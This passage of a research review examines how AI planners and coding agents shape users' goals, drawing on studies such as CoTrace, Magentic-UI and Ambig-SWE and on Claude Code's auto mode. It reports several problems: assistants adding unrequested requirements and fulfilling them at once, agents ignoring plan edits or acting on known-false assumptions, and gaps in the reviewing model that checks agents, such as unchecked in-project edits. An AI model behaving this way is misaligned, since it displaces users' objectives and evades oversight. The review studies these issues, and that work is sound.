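Mozannar and colleagues give four reasons for letting people and agents plan together. Planning together can reveal that the agent has misunderstood an ambiguous request before it spends hours on the wrong task. People may know something the agent does not, for example that a charger for their laptop is officially sold only on the manufacturer's site. They may also plan better than the agent in some fields. And they can follow the agent's work more easily once they know the plan.

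Only the first reason can directly concern what the person wants. Choosing the right shop for a charger, planning more skilfully and monitoring the agent mostly help achieve a goal that is already settled.

The researchers tested the benefits of human help by having language models play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find correct answers using the web, files and code. Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o.

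| Help available | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| A simulated user with a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| A simulated user with GPT-4o and a human-written solution plan | 51.9% |

These gains do not measure the effect of editing plans, because besides giving feedback on the plan, the simulated users helped the agent when it got stuck and supplied an answer when it failed to give one. With the second simulated user, the agent asked for help in 10% of tasks and relied on that user for the final answer in 18%. The researchers had prompted this user not to reveal the answer in its notes, but it sometimes did.

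Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. But the simulated users had a stronger model or a human-written solution, and real people can make a good plan worse, as the alarm task showed.

### Real users of Magentic-UI

The team also watched 12 people use the system for an hour. Their main tasks were to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They ran all three at once and could try a task of their own if time allowed.

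Seven of the 12 participants edited plans to include subjective preferences. This is some of the most direct evidence that people edit plans to change the goals as well as the steps, even when researchers have supplied the task. Several found it easy to say how they wanted the plan to go, and one found editing easier than writing a plan from scratch. But three complained that the agent had not incorporated their changes. When edits have no effect, users can think they have control that they lack.

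Participants also let some problems pass. One noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that it had found only five of the six recipes and called the result "probably good enough". The task was to find all six, so this participant in effect settled for a lower goal, but may not have cared about the sixth recipe because they hadn't chosen the task.

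The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only 5 of the 12 participants agreed that they would like to use it frequently. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much plan editing contributed to either result.

### What acceptance leaves out

Requiring approval gives people time to stop a plan before it has consequences. If they can also edit the plan, they have more options than voters in the agenda-setter model, who can only accept or refuse a proposal. Editing protects their objectives only if they notice what they want to change and the agent follows the edit.

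Many choices never appear in the plan that a user accepts. In the flight task, neither the request nor the draft plan specified a travel class, and the plan only instructed the assistant to select a suitable flight. The assistant then booked economy, and the researchers counted both the plan and the result as correct. Economy is a reasonable guess, but it puts price ahead of comfort, and someone who edited only the plan would not have seen that choice. The television repair plan also included a preference that wasn't in the request, for the nearest authorised provider, but a participant could see it in the plan and change it.

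Short plans can leave out even more. In three of the four sets of benchmark tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps. One example plan is to find recent papers on a topic and then put them in a spreadsheet. A user who accepts it has not decided which papers count as relevant. A longer plan could show more of these choices, but participants in several of the studies already found plans too wordy or detailed.

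Approving individual actions can fill some of these gaps. Magentic-UI asks the user before it does anything that its developers or a language-model judge consider hard to reverse. Four participants wanted a third option besides yes and no, and six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Frequent requests can also lead people to stop reading them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that agent interfaces increasingly make it easy to waive approvals altogether.

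In most of these studies, the researchers supplied the goal. He and colleagues wrote all six tasks, and the Magentic-UI team set its benchmark questions and the three main tasks for its users. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people answered set questions by revising drafts that could contain errors. The Cocoa participants worked on their own questions, but the researchers did not compare participants' objectives before and after planning, or give them agents that leaned towards different objectives.

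## Experiments on stated requirements, clarifying questions and visible assumptions

By the time someone edits a draft plan, the planner has already made its first choices. A person can also act earlier, by stating her requirements at the start or answering the planner's questions, and the planner can help by showing its assumptions. Researchers have tested each of these designs, mostly with language models playing the user, and have learned more about the quality of the results than about whose objectives the results serve.

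### Users who say less

Kim and colleagues used CoTrace, their method of tracing requirements to speakers, to study what happens when users are less specific. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user and the assistant in every combination, writing literature reviews, planning trips and analysing tables of data. In one condition, the researchers told the simulated user that it could give vague directions. In another, it could ask open questions and let the assistant turn them into requirements. Each condition had 96 sessions.

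| Simulated user | Requirements from the user | Requirements from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 69.35% | 30.65% |
| Could be vague | 30.36% | 69.64% |
| Could ask open questions | 48.53% | 51.47% |

In one session, a vague user suggested two mathematical topics that a literature review might cover. The assistant then added its own requirements, including that the review be a single narrative with no subheadings. A travel planner could do the same when a visitor asks for "a relaxed day".

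But the assistant's share can rise just because the user states fewer requirements. If the assistant adds four requirements, its share is 31% (4/13) when the user states nine and 67% (4/6) when the user states two. The simulated users stated fewer requirements in both conditions, so the percentages alone don't show how much more the assistants added.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In half of the sessions, the assistant had to send a message before each use of a tool, such as a web search. In the rest, it could choose whether to send one. Vagueness raised the assistant's share by 31.8 points when messages were required and 17.8 when they were optional, but the overall increase was 39 points, higher than either. The overall figure may give more weight to sessions with many requirements. Still, the share rose in both groups, which supports asking people to state their requirements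 first.

### Why more communication can mean more influence

Requiring assistants to send a message before each tool call had a large effect of its own. Across 288 runs, assistants contributed directly to 42.9% of the requirements under this rule, compared with 24.5% when they could act silently.

Kim and colleagues explain that an assistant that has to write before acting will often announce a plan or propose a next step, either of which can introduce a requirement. Assistants that could act silently usually wrote after using a tool, mainly to report what they had done. The compulsory messages also lengthened conversations from an average of 13.7 turns to 17.0, which gave both sides more chances to react to each other.

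However, CoTrace counts only stated requirements. Suppose a visitor states three requirements, and her planner decides on an 08:00 start and a cathedral visit. The planner's share is 1/4 (25%) if it states only the cathedral visit as a requirement, and 2/5 (40%) if it states both. The itinerary is the same either way, but stating both gives her a chance to object to the early start.

The messages may therefore have increased the assistants' influence, made existing influence easier to see, or both. To find out, researchers would need to compare the finished work and what users wanted before and after. Until then, developers should be careful about treating a low CoTrace share as a sign that a planner respects people's objectives, since they could lower the share by making the planner say less.

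### What the quality result covers

In the simulations, the number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the output (−0.002, or −0.011 when calculated from ranks). This seems to be evidence against the idea that planners who influence objectives less might produce worse plans.

But that number includes the user's requirements as well as the assistant's. Two sessions could each produce ten requirements, with the assistant supplying two in one and eight in the other, and they would count the same in the correlation. The correlation therefore can't show that limiting the assistant's influence doesn't reduce quality. It also leaves out travel planning, for which Kim and colleagues reported no separate measure of quality. A better test would compare the quality of the work done for users who were vague with the quality of the work done for users who were specific.

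The researchers also found that the final outputs met 75.1% of the requirements assistants had created and 62.7% of those users had created. But assistants carried out about a third of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. Without these, the figure for assistants fell to 61.5%. A planner can raise this kind of score by stating that the day must include a cathedral visit and immediately adding one, whether or not the visitor wants it.

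### Clarifying questions when the user knows the answer

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether questions help coding agents with incomplete instructions. They started with 500 reports of real software problems and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. Agents then tried to fix the software in three settings:

- with the full report;
- with only the vague version;
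- with the vague version and a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

Asking questions improved performance by up to 74% compared with working from the vague version alone. With a relative gain of 74%, an agent that had solved 20 problems in 100 would solve about 35. All six models improved significantly, but none fully made up for the missing information. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it achieved with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

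The agents asked questions because the researchers' prompt required it. Without such an instruction, they usually guessed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether models could tell vague reports from complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so with notable accuracy, at 89% and 84%.

Some of the agents' questions were about the error or how the software should behave, which is close to asking about the objective. The others asked which files to change, which is a question about means that an agent could answer by searching the code. Qwen 3 Coder solved slightly fewer problems when it was told the file locations (52.4%) than when it wasn't (55.4%), because it often searched for them anyway. A travel planner could similarly use up a visitor's patience by asking for a museum's opening hours, which it could look up, without asking whether she wants to go to one.

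These results are good evidence that questions improve quality when the user has a settled objective and knows the answers. They can't show whether questions change objectives, because the simulated user answered only from the report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that they were not trying to simulate real users. A real visitor whose planner asks "Museum or gallery?" might pick one and forget that she wanted to spend the afternoon in a café.

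### What models fill in

A planner that doesn't ask has to rely on its defaults. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They compiled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only some of the requirements for its task.

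In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and much worse on requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. This suggests that defaults are least reliable when the right choice depends heavily on a person's circumstances.

Defaults can also change when developers update a model. When they released a new version, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A visitor who never specifies a pace could get a slower or busier day from the same request after an update.

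Stating every requirement can also make results worse. The models followed each stated requirement less well as prompts grew longer, and performance dropped by as much as 19%. Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by 4.8% on average by letting software choose which requirements to state, leaving out those that the model already met. This could also make prompts 43% shorter. But whether the plan meets the omitted requirements depends on the model's defaults again. A planner could avoid this by giving the model the shorter list and checking the plan against the visitor's full list.

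Language models drafted the requirements in this experiment, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three people considered important. The results therefore concern what a developer might reasonably want from a travel adviser, which may differ from what a particular traveller wants.

### Assumptions that an agent can check

Some assumptions come from the user's own words. For example, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" implies that only one reservation fits that name. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that an agent should act on such an assumption only if it has seen that the assumption is true, the user has settled the matter when asked, or the agent has told the user about the assumption while the action can still be undone.

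They tested 36 agents on tasks of this kind, varying what a search revealed about a second matching record.

| What the search returned | Runs in which the agents acted |
|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% |
| One of two records, and a count of two | 54% |
| Both records | 20% |

Many agents went ahead even though the count showed that the assumption was false. Better models made more use of this warning. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study never went ahead when the search tool counted or listed the second record, but they did in 93% to 100% of runs when it gave no sign that the record existed.

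Stating an assumption explicitly sometimes helped. In another set of tasks, users asked an agent to delete something, such as a folder that contained one item. Agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% when the user wrongly said that the folder was empty. But agents were more likely to cancel a reservation when the user said that it was the only match (78% of runs, up from 65%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check claims about the record they are about to change but tend to trust claims about other records.

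Asking a well-chosen question had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. The researchers gave some customers in a simulated shop a namesake with the same postcode. When the search returned the namesake first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. In another version, the search withheld both accounts until the user supplied a street address. This prevented the error, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no namesake. The simulated customers always knew their address and gave it truthfully.

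When actions were reversible, agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. However, most of those that acted told the user about the second record in no more than half of their runs, and reversibility protects only users who know there is something to undo.

All of these assumptions were about facts, so a record could prove them wrong. But a planner can't look up whether "relaxed" means three stops. Although past trips may offer a clue, the visitor might want something different this time. The planner therefore has to ask about objectives or disclose its assumptions about them, however thoroughly it searches.

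### Writing the objective down

Another approach is to turn a request into an explicit specification, a short record of what the software thinks the person wants, before carrying it out. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, studied this with business questions such as what would happen to customer losses if complaints fell by half. Their specifications record six things:

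- which data the question covers;
- which outcome matters;
- what changes;
- which constraints apply;
- whether to minimise, maximise or reach a target;
- what kind of analysis to run.

The researchers first had three models build interactive tools directly from the questions, without a specification. Between 17% and 45% of the tools didn't work, depending on the model. Many of the others looked fine but answered the wrong question. Where a question had an objective, up to 77.5% of working tools got it wrong, and up to 58.2% got its constraints wrong. In one case, the user wanted to know how to exceed $950,000 in sales. The tool reported a maximum of $933,027, partly because it had searched too narrow a range of changes, so someone who trusted it might have given up an achievable goal.

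In the main test, three models each wrote specifications for 405 questions, or 1,215 in all. At first, 52.42% were correct. Targeted repair, in which a prompt told the model what kind of error to fix, raised this to 80.42%, leaving nearly 240 specifications wrong.

The improvement shows that errors are easier to correct when each one is in a named field. It does not show that the models understood requests better, since almost half of the specifications were wrong at first. It also depended on people finding the errors by comparing the specifications with agreed answers. When Gathani and colleagues asked language models to judge whether a specification contained an error, the models were right only 64% of the time. An ordinary user would have no agreed answers to check against, although she would know what she had meant.

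Two coders who read the questions carefully initially interpreted 179 of the 405 (44.2%) differently and had to agree on one interpretation for each. In real use, only the person who asked the question could settle such a difference.

A field for the objective may also lead the software to supply one that the user never stated. The researchers illustrate the specification with a question about what would happen to customer losses, and they give "minimize churn" as an example of what the objective field might contain. The question didn't state that objective, though it is a sensible guess for a business. A travel planner with a compulsory field for "main attraction" could similarly add a cathedral that the traveler never mentioned. Allowing fields to stay blank, or marking values as the planner's guesses, would reduce this risk.

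### Showing goals during a conversation

A specification could also stay on screen while people work. In *OnGoal*, Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a chat interface that lists the user's goals and uses a language model to judge whether each reply meets, contradicts or ignores them. The interface explains each judgement and highlights the relevant text.

Twenty people used a chat assistant to write an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as formal and informal language. Half used OnGoal, and the other half used an ordinary chat with the same list of six goals beside it but no judgements.

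| Average | Ordinary chat | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Goals met, according to the software | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Goals ignored, according to the software | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Participants' rating of whether a goal was met, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Mental demand | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The display made the task feel easier but showed no sign of helping people meet more goals. Participants were still more inclined to think that their goals had been met, although the margins of error for the two ratings overlap slightly. Some changed their answer from "no" to "yes" after reading the software's explanation. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have adopted the software's standard for what counts as formal language.

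One participant described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". Participants also rated the judgements as less accurate than the software's list of their goals. The study used fixed goals, but it suggests that displaying goals can influence how people interpret them. OnGoal can also merge goals or replace an old goal with a newer one that contradicts it. Users can normally lock a goal to prevent this, but Coscia and colleagues disabled that control during the experiment.

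People can also learn about a planner's choices after the plan is made. In CoTrace's user study, nine of the ten participants said the analysis showed them something new about the collaboration. One was surprised by how many decisions the assistant had made without being told to, and another resolved to write more specific prompts. Kim and colleagues caution that the displayed scores may have anchored participants' judgements. The analysis came too late to change those plans, and the study did not test whether participants' next requests were more specific.

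### Can people state their criteria first?

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that people asked for their requirements at the start often don't know them. Nine professionals who worked with language models used a tool for defining what counts as a good output. They could write criteria themselves, accept suggestions or grade some examples first.

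Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them define those criteria. Even those who graded examples first kept refining their criteria, and some changed earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and concluded that nobody could settle all the criteria before looking at outputs.

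We can't tell from nine people working on a supplied task how common this is, but the finding fits other evidence that preferences form during planning. It also means the order of examples could matter. A visitor who first sees a rushed itinerary may add a rule about rest, but the same visitor might ask for more sights after first seeing a dull one.

A later experiment suggests that criteria usually develop without reversing. In the DiscoverLLM study, Kim and colleagues (a different group from CoTrace's) had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants: an ordinary Qwen3-8B model, the same model with instructions to help users discover what they wanted, or one with extra training for that purpose. The researchers read all the conversations and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four (5.3%).

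That doesn't contradict the earlier study, because people can add and refine criteria without reversing any. But the writing sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and the count included only changes of mind that showed up in the conversation. Someone planning a holiday over several weeks has more time to reconsider.

Both studies are evidence against forms where people must list all their requirements and can't change them later. They are weaker evidence against asking for a few requirements at the start and letting people revise them. Suppose a visitor says she won't start before 10:00, and the planner later tells her the cathedral tower is open only at 09:00. She can make an exception, drop the rule or skip the tower. The planner still influenced her by mentioning the tower, but she knows which requirement she is changing. If she had never stated the rule, the planner could have scheduled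 an early start without her realising there was a choice.

For this to work, the planner must not change the list without telling the user. It could keep the old version, record what prompted each change and ask whether an exception applies only to this trip. None of these experiments compared a revisable list with a fixed one or with no list, so this design is a reasonable proposal that still needs testing.

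### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users let researchers run hundreds of conversations and change one thing at a time. These simulations can show whether agents ask for missing information and whether the answers improve results against a known target. But researchers have to decide in advance how a simulated user thinks, and that decision can determine the outcome.

In Ambig-SWE, the user knew the whole answer and never tired of questions. The vague users in CoTrace were vague because their instructions allowed it, not because they didn't know what they wanted. DiscoverLLM's simulated users could discover only preferences that the researchers had derived from an existing piece of writing. They could never abandon a preference or acquire one from outside the conversation, so the simulation couldn't show a planner talking someone into a new aim.

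Kim and colleagues checked their results by changing the model that simulated the user, and their trained assistants still did best. This makes it less likely that the result depended on how one model behaves, but every simulated user shared the same basic account of how preferences form.

Their experiment with people is a more useful check, and its results only partly matched the simulation. With simulated users, the ordinary model did better at creative writing when the researchers instructed it to help people discover their intents. Among real participants, 84% rated their interaction with the trained model at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the instructed one. Some people felt that the instructed model wasted time before starting to write. If the three groups were equal in size, these gaps amount to one or two people each, and satisfaction ratings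 don't measure whether people discovered their preferences. Still, the complaint about wasted time points to a drawback that the simulation's discovery score did not include.

Participants praised the trained assistant for seeming to know what they needed, and one said it "anticipated what I was thinking". Unlike simulated users, they had no written list of preferences to show whether the assistant had recognised an existing wish or suggested a new one.

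## Records of real use and the interfaces of current AI agents

Users bring their own preferences to real conversations, unlike in simulations. Logs of these conversations show how much assistants contribute to people's stated goals in ordinary use, but not what people would have wanted without an assistant. Developers' records of their own products add some evidence about which controls people use.

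### Who shapes goals in real conversations

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations from ShareChat, a public dataset of exchanges with commercial chatbots. They selected 293 conversations about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. Users did most of the goal-shaping in all four categories. The models did 11% to 26% of it, but 96% to 99% of the execution.

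The models contributed more as goals became more specific. They rarely introduced the overall outcome, such as a one-day itinerary, but they contributed more to subgoals, such as a plan for the afternoon, and the most to individual requirements. They introduced 37.74% of the requirements in the planning conversations. Their share of the shaping can still be much smaller, because CoTrace also gives users points for earlier messages that led an assistant to introduce a requirement.

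Whether these detailed requirements concern ends or means seems to depend on the task. In programming and data analysis, assistants often added technical constraints, assumptions about the user's computer and checks that the result was correct. Most of these are means, and users seldom specified them. In data analysis, assistants eventually introduced more requirements than users did.

In writing and planning, assistants introduced a smaller share of the requirements, but these largely resembled the users' own. Kim and colleagues interpret this as assistants elaborating on the kinds of requirements that users could also have introduced. This case matters more for someone who wants to keep control of her objectives, because an assistant that decides how many sights belong in a relaxed day is making a choice the visitor would normally make. The researchers judged the resemblance from a plot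 that places requirements with similar meanings close together, and they offer the plot only as an illustration.

The percentages also come from conversations with an earlier generation of models. The OpenAI conversations were with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and 51 of the 76 planning conversations were with Grok, whose model version the researchers didn't know.

### Drafts that prompt new requirements

Kim and colleagues also examined how a user's messages led the assistant to introduce a requirement, and vice versa. One researcher identified 11 patterns and grouped them into four types. The team then classified 30 requirements from users and 30 from assistants.

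| What led to the requirement | User's requirement, influenced by the assistant | Assistant's requirement, influenced by the user |
|---|---|---|
| A draft, a plan or background information | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| A broad goal or an implied preference | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| A list of options, a request or an invitation to continue | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| A problem with the work so far | 0% | 3.3% |
| Unclear | 16.7% | 6.7% |

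Assistants mostly influenced users by showing them something. In 11 of the 30 cases in the first column, the assistant delivered a draft and the user asked for a refinement. The influence of users on assistants came mostly from leaving details unspecified, and in nine of the 30 cases in the second column, the assistant turned a broad goal into a concrete requirement. Each requirement accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so only the large differences are informative.

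Because CoTrace counts drafting as execution, the importance of drafts suggests that the 11% to 26% range understates the models' influence on goals.

As conversations went on, users more often stated requirements after some indirect influence from the assistant. This finding was the most sensitive to labelling errors. When the researchers added errors to 30% of the labels, it held in 86% of their trials, while their three other main findings held in every trial.

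### Chat assistants and agents

The same method gives much lower figures for autonomous agents, which can use tools without reporting each step. Kim and colleagues compared the ShareChat conversations with logs of real people working with agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Requirements from chat assistants | Requirements from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.11% | 5.33% |
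| Data analysis | 47.03% | 5.56% |
| Planning | 37.74% | 18.35% |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the comparison was observational, and the two sets of logs came from different users, tasks and models. As in the team's simulations of compulsory messages, some of the difference may also reflect how much the agents wrote rather than how much they decided.

The gap was smallest in planning, where chat assistants introduced about twice the share that agents did, compared with six times in writing and eight in data analysis. Kim and colleagues don't explain why, but the result means that a user can't assume an agent will leave a plan's requirements to her, even by a measure that ignores the agent's unstated choices.

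### What people noticed afterwards

CoTrace's user study also tested whether people recognise an assistant's influence. Ten participants planned a day for their parents with a chatbot, then rated their own contribution and the chatbot's from 1 to 5. They rated both again after looking at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation.

| Rating | Average change | Average size of change, in either direction |
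|---|---|---|
| Own goal-shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's goal-shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Own execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |

On average, people gave themselves slightly more credit for shaping the goals and the chatbot slightly less. One would expect the opposite if people generally overlooked the chatbot's influence on their goals. But individual ratings changed a lot in both directions. Across the ten participants, ratings of the chatbot's goal-shaping changed by −0.4 points on average, and the average size of the change was 1.6 points, so the increases totaled 6 points and the decreases 10. Some people had given the chatbot too little credit by CoTrace's standard, and others too much.

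In the study's main result, participants' average rating of their own execution fell by 1.8 points, and nobody's rating rose. This is also relevant to objectives, because the survey gave "determining where to go or not to go" as an example of execution, and choosing a cathedral over a café can be a choice of ends. Participants may have realised that the chatbot had made more of those choices than they had thought. One said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions."

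Participants may have made some of these changes because they anchored on the displayed scores, although Kim and colleagues note that participants' comments suggest they also used the explanations beside the scores. In the 638 conversations, CoTrace attributed nearly all execution to the models. If it did the same here, someone who copied its scores would have lowered their own rating sharply. Showing some participants the explanations without the scores would help separate the two effects.

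Participants also planned a day with another person. CoTrace classed 14.8% of the influential messages between people as indirect influence, compared with 25.3% in the chatbot conversations. Several participants described more discussion with their human partner. One received "a lot of pushback" on suggested places, and another's partner asked questions that led them to revisit their initial goal. People can evidently change each other's objectives too, but they seem to do so more openly. However, participants were planning for their parents with the chatbot but would be travelling themselves in the task with another person, which gave them more reason to discuss what they wanted.

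### What current coding agents ask

Coding agents show how developers now divide choices between the user and the software. These agents ask what the user wants, how they should achieve it, and whether they may take a particular action. The last question is about permission, and a user can answer it without discussing her objective.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode in which it reads the project and writes a plan but normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. Users can edit the plan in a text editor or tell the agent to keep planning. When they approve it, they also choose whether to review each edit or let the agent continue without routine permission requests. The agent can ask multiple-choice questions when several approaches would work, and Anthropic says it does this especially often in plan mode.

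Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the command line, also has a plan mode in which it can't change the project. In this mode, the agent asks questions to clarify the user's goals and then proposes a strategy for review, according to *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026).

OpenAI puts more emphasis on a written request. Its *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, recommends stating the goal, the context, the constraints and what must be true when the task is done. It also suggests that a user with only a rough idea ask Codex to interview her and challenge her assumptions. In a separate Goal mode, described in OpenAI's *Prompting*, the user's written goal is both the first instruction and the test of whether the task is complete.

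| Feature | What the user does | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: multiple-choice questions | Picks an approach | Means, sometimes ends |
| Claude Code: plan mode | Edits, approves or rejects a plan | Means, and any ends the plan states |
| Claude Code: Manual mode | Approves most edits, commands and network requests | Permission |
| Gemini CLI: plan mode | Answers questions about goals, then reviews a strategy | Ends, then means |
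| Codex: recommended request | States a goal, context, constraints and a finishing condition | Ends and hard constraints |
| Codex: interview | Answers questions about a rough idea | Ends |
| Codex: Goal mode | Writes a goal that decides when the work is finished | Ends |
| Codex: approval setting | Decides when Codex must ask before running a command | Permission |

Goal mode comes closest to requiring a written specification, and it makes omissions more serious. Suppose a developer's goal is for a shop's checkout page to load in under a second. Codex could achieve this by removing a panel of recommended products. The page would pass the written test, even if the developer would have preferred a slower page with the panel. The recommended request can include a constraint to keep the panel, but only if the developer thinks of it in time.

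The multiple-choice questions cover only the decisions that the agent treats as open. For example, an agent that assumes a shop needs customer accounts might ask which login system to use but not whether customers should have to log in.

### Fewer questions by default

By late 2026, new interactive sessions of Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor normally started in what Anthropic calls auto mode. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe or outside the request, which removes most requests for permission. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though the agent still asks if the user's instructions clearly depend on an answer.

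Removing permission requests and removing questions about the user's goals are separate changes. A developer may be glad to stop approving routine commands but still want to say what the software is for. Another setting, meant for automated jobs and restricted environments, rejects every action that would normally need the user's approval and also blocks the tool that the agent uses to ask multiple-choice questions. An agent could skip permission requests and still ask about goals, since a reviewing model can check whether a command is dangerous but can't detect a preference the user hasn't stated.

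In the experiment by He and colleagues, the automatic assistant often picked a route through Japan that didn't match the request, which shows why the difference matters.

Small interface details can also matter. In Claude Code's terminal, Shift+Tab switches between modes and normally takes the user out of plan mode. When a plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it. A user who meant to leave plan mode could therefore approve a plan by mistake, and a log would show only the approval.

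### Plans that leave out the purpose

A user who reviews a plan can correct its objective only if the plan states one. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers saved in open-source projects. These plans most often contained steps to implement, files to change, and tests to run.

The paper recommends that tools include these three sections in every plan by default. That would make plans easier to carry out and check, but none of the sections directly covers why anyone wants the change or what they would give up for it. Tests come closest because they define success, but a test can confirm that a feature works without showing that anyone needed it. If the default template had a section for the purpose of the change and the agent's guesses about that purpose, reviewers could challenge them.

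An Anthropic course includes a sample plan for a feature that lets insurance customers check the status of their claims. An engineer first writes down the intent in a separate file, and the agent's plan then lists the files, the order of work, the risks and the proof that the feature works. Part of that proof is a screenshot that matches a design someone has already approved. The written intent gives the plan a fixed objective, but an engineer who reads only the plan will mostly be reviewing how the agent will pursue it.

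It is unclear whether plan files improve the work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans* proposes comparing code changes made with and without a plan by how long developers took to accept them and how often they later undid them. This would measure quality, but developers could still keep a change that serves an objective the agent introduced.

### How often people use these controls

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, which can study the use of its own product. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, list the important decisions in each, and attribute each decision to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

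This resembles the pattern in the ShareChat conversations, where people also set most of the direction and models supplied most of the detail. But Anthropic's "planning" category includes both what to do and what counts as finished, which can be ends, and which approach to take, which is usually a means. Suppose an agent makes three of the ten planning decisions in a session, so the user's share is 70%. The user has kept her objectives if all three decisions concern the approach, but if one of them is that the work is finished, the agent has settled part of the objective.

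In the report, the model also rated users' expertise in the task, partly by how precisely they gave directions and what they asked the agent to verify. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, sessions rated novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. This is consistent with clear requirements helping, but experts also know more about the problem, and the expertise ratings came from the same transcripts as the judgements of success.

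An earlier report, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers approvals and interruptions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

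Those figures date from when users had to approve actions unless they changed the settings. Auto mode is now the usual default, so a session without manual approvals no longer shows that the user chose to work that way.

Anthropic also had its model classify why the agent stopped working before a task was over.

| Reason the agent stopped | Share | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Means, sometimes ends |
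| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Ends or means |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | Permission |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | Permission |

On this classification, the agent asked for permission or access in 23% of its stops and tried to clarify the request in 13%. People interrupted it most often to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and only 5% of the time to change the requirements. If that 5% also applied to experienced users, they would interrupt to change requirements in about 0.45% of turns (0.09 × 0.05). Users must change requirements more often than that, since they can also wait for the agent to finish and then ask for something else.

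These figures don't show how often users edit a proposed plan or approve one unchanged, or how they respond to the agent's questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* doesn't report those rates. The much smaller Cocoa lab study gives a rough idea of how often people edit: its 16 researchers edited a third of the steps they completed. They were trying a new tool under observation, so people may well edit less in ordinary use.

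Companies could calculate these rates from their own records. In the workflow that Anthropic teaches, the team logs each plan, its revisions and the name of the person who accepted it. Records of what agents do seem to be less common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that only 20% of them logged or audited their agents' actions. It also proposes a hypothesis for later research, that developers review approval requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows.

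Edit rates alone would still be hard to interpret, as they were for Cocoa. It would help to record whether each edit changed an end or a means, and to ask a sample of users what they wanted before they saw the plan.

### Keeping an agent to the agreed scope

A clearly stated objective protects the user only if the agent keeps to it. Some people who tried Magentic-UI complained that it ignored their edits to the plan, and an agent that runs longer without supervision has more opportunities to do this.

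Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode to enforce the scope of a user's request, though it sometimes fails. A reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. By default, it blocks actions such as deleting files that existed before the session, releasing software to customers, or sending code to a project the user hasn't named. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval.

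Claude Code automatically approves most edits to files in the user's own project, without sending them to the reviewing model. An agent could therefore spend an hour building a feature nobody requested, and the reviewing model might never check it as long as the agent worked inside the project. The list of blocked actions mainly guards against damage and leaks, which are easier to recognise than a change of purpose.

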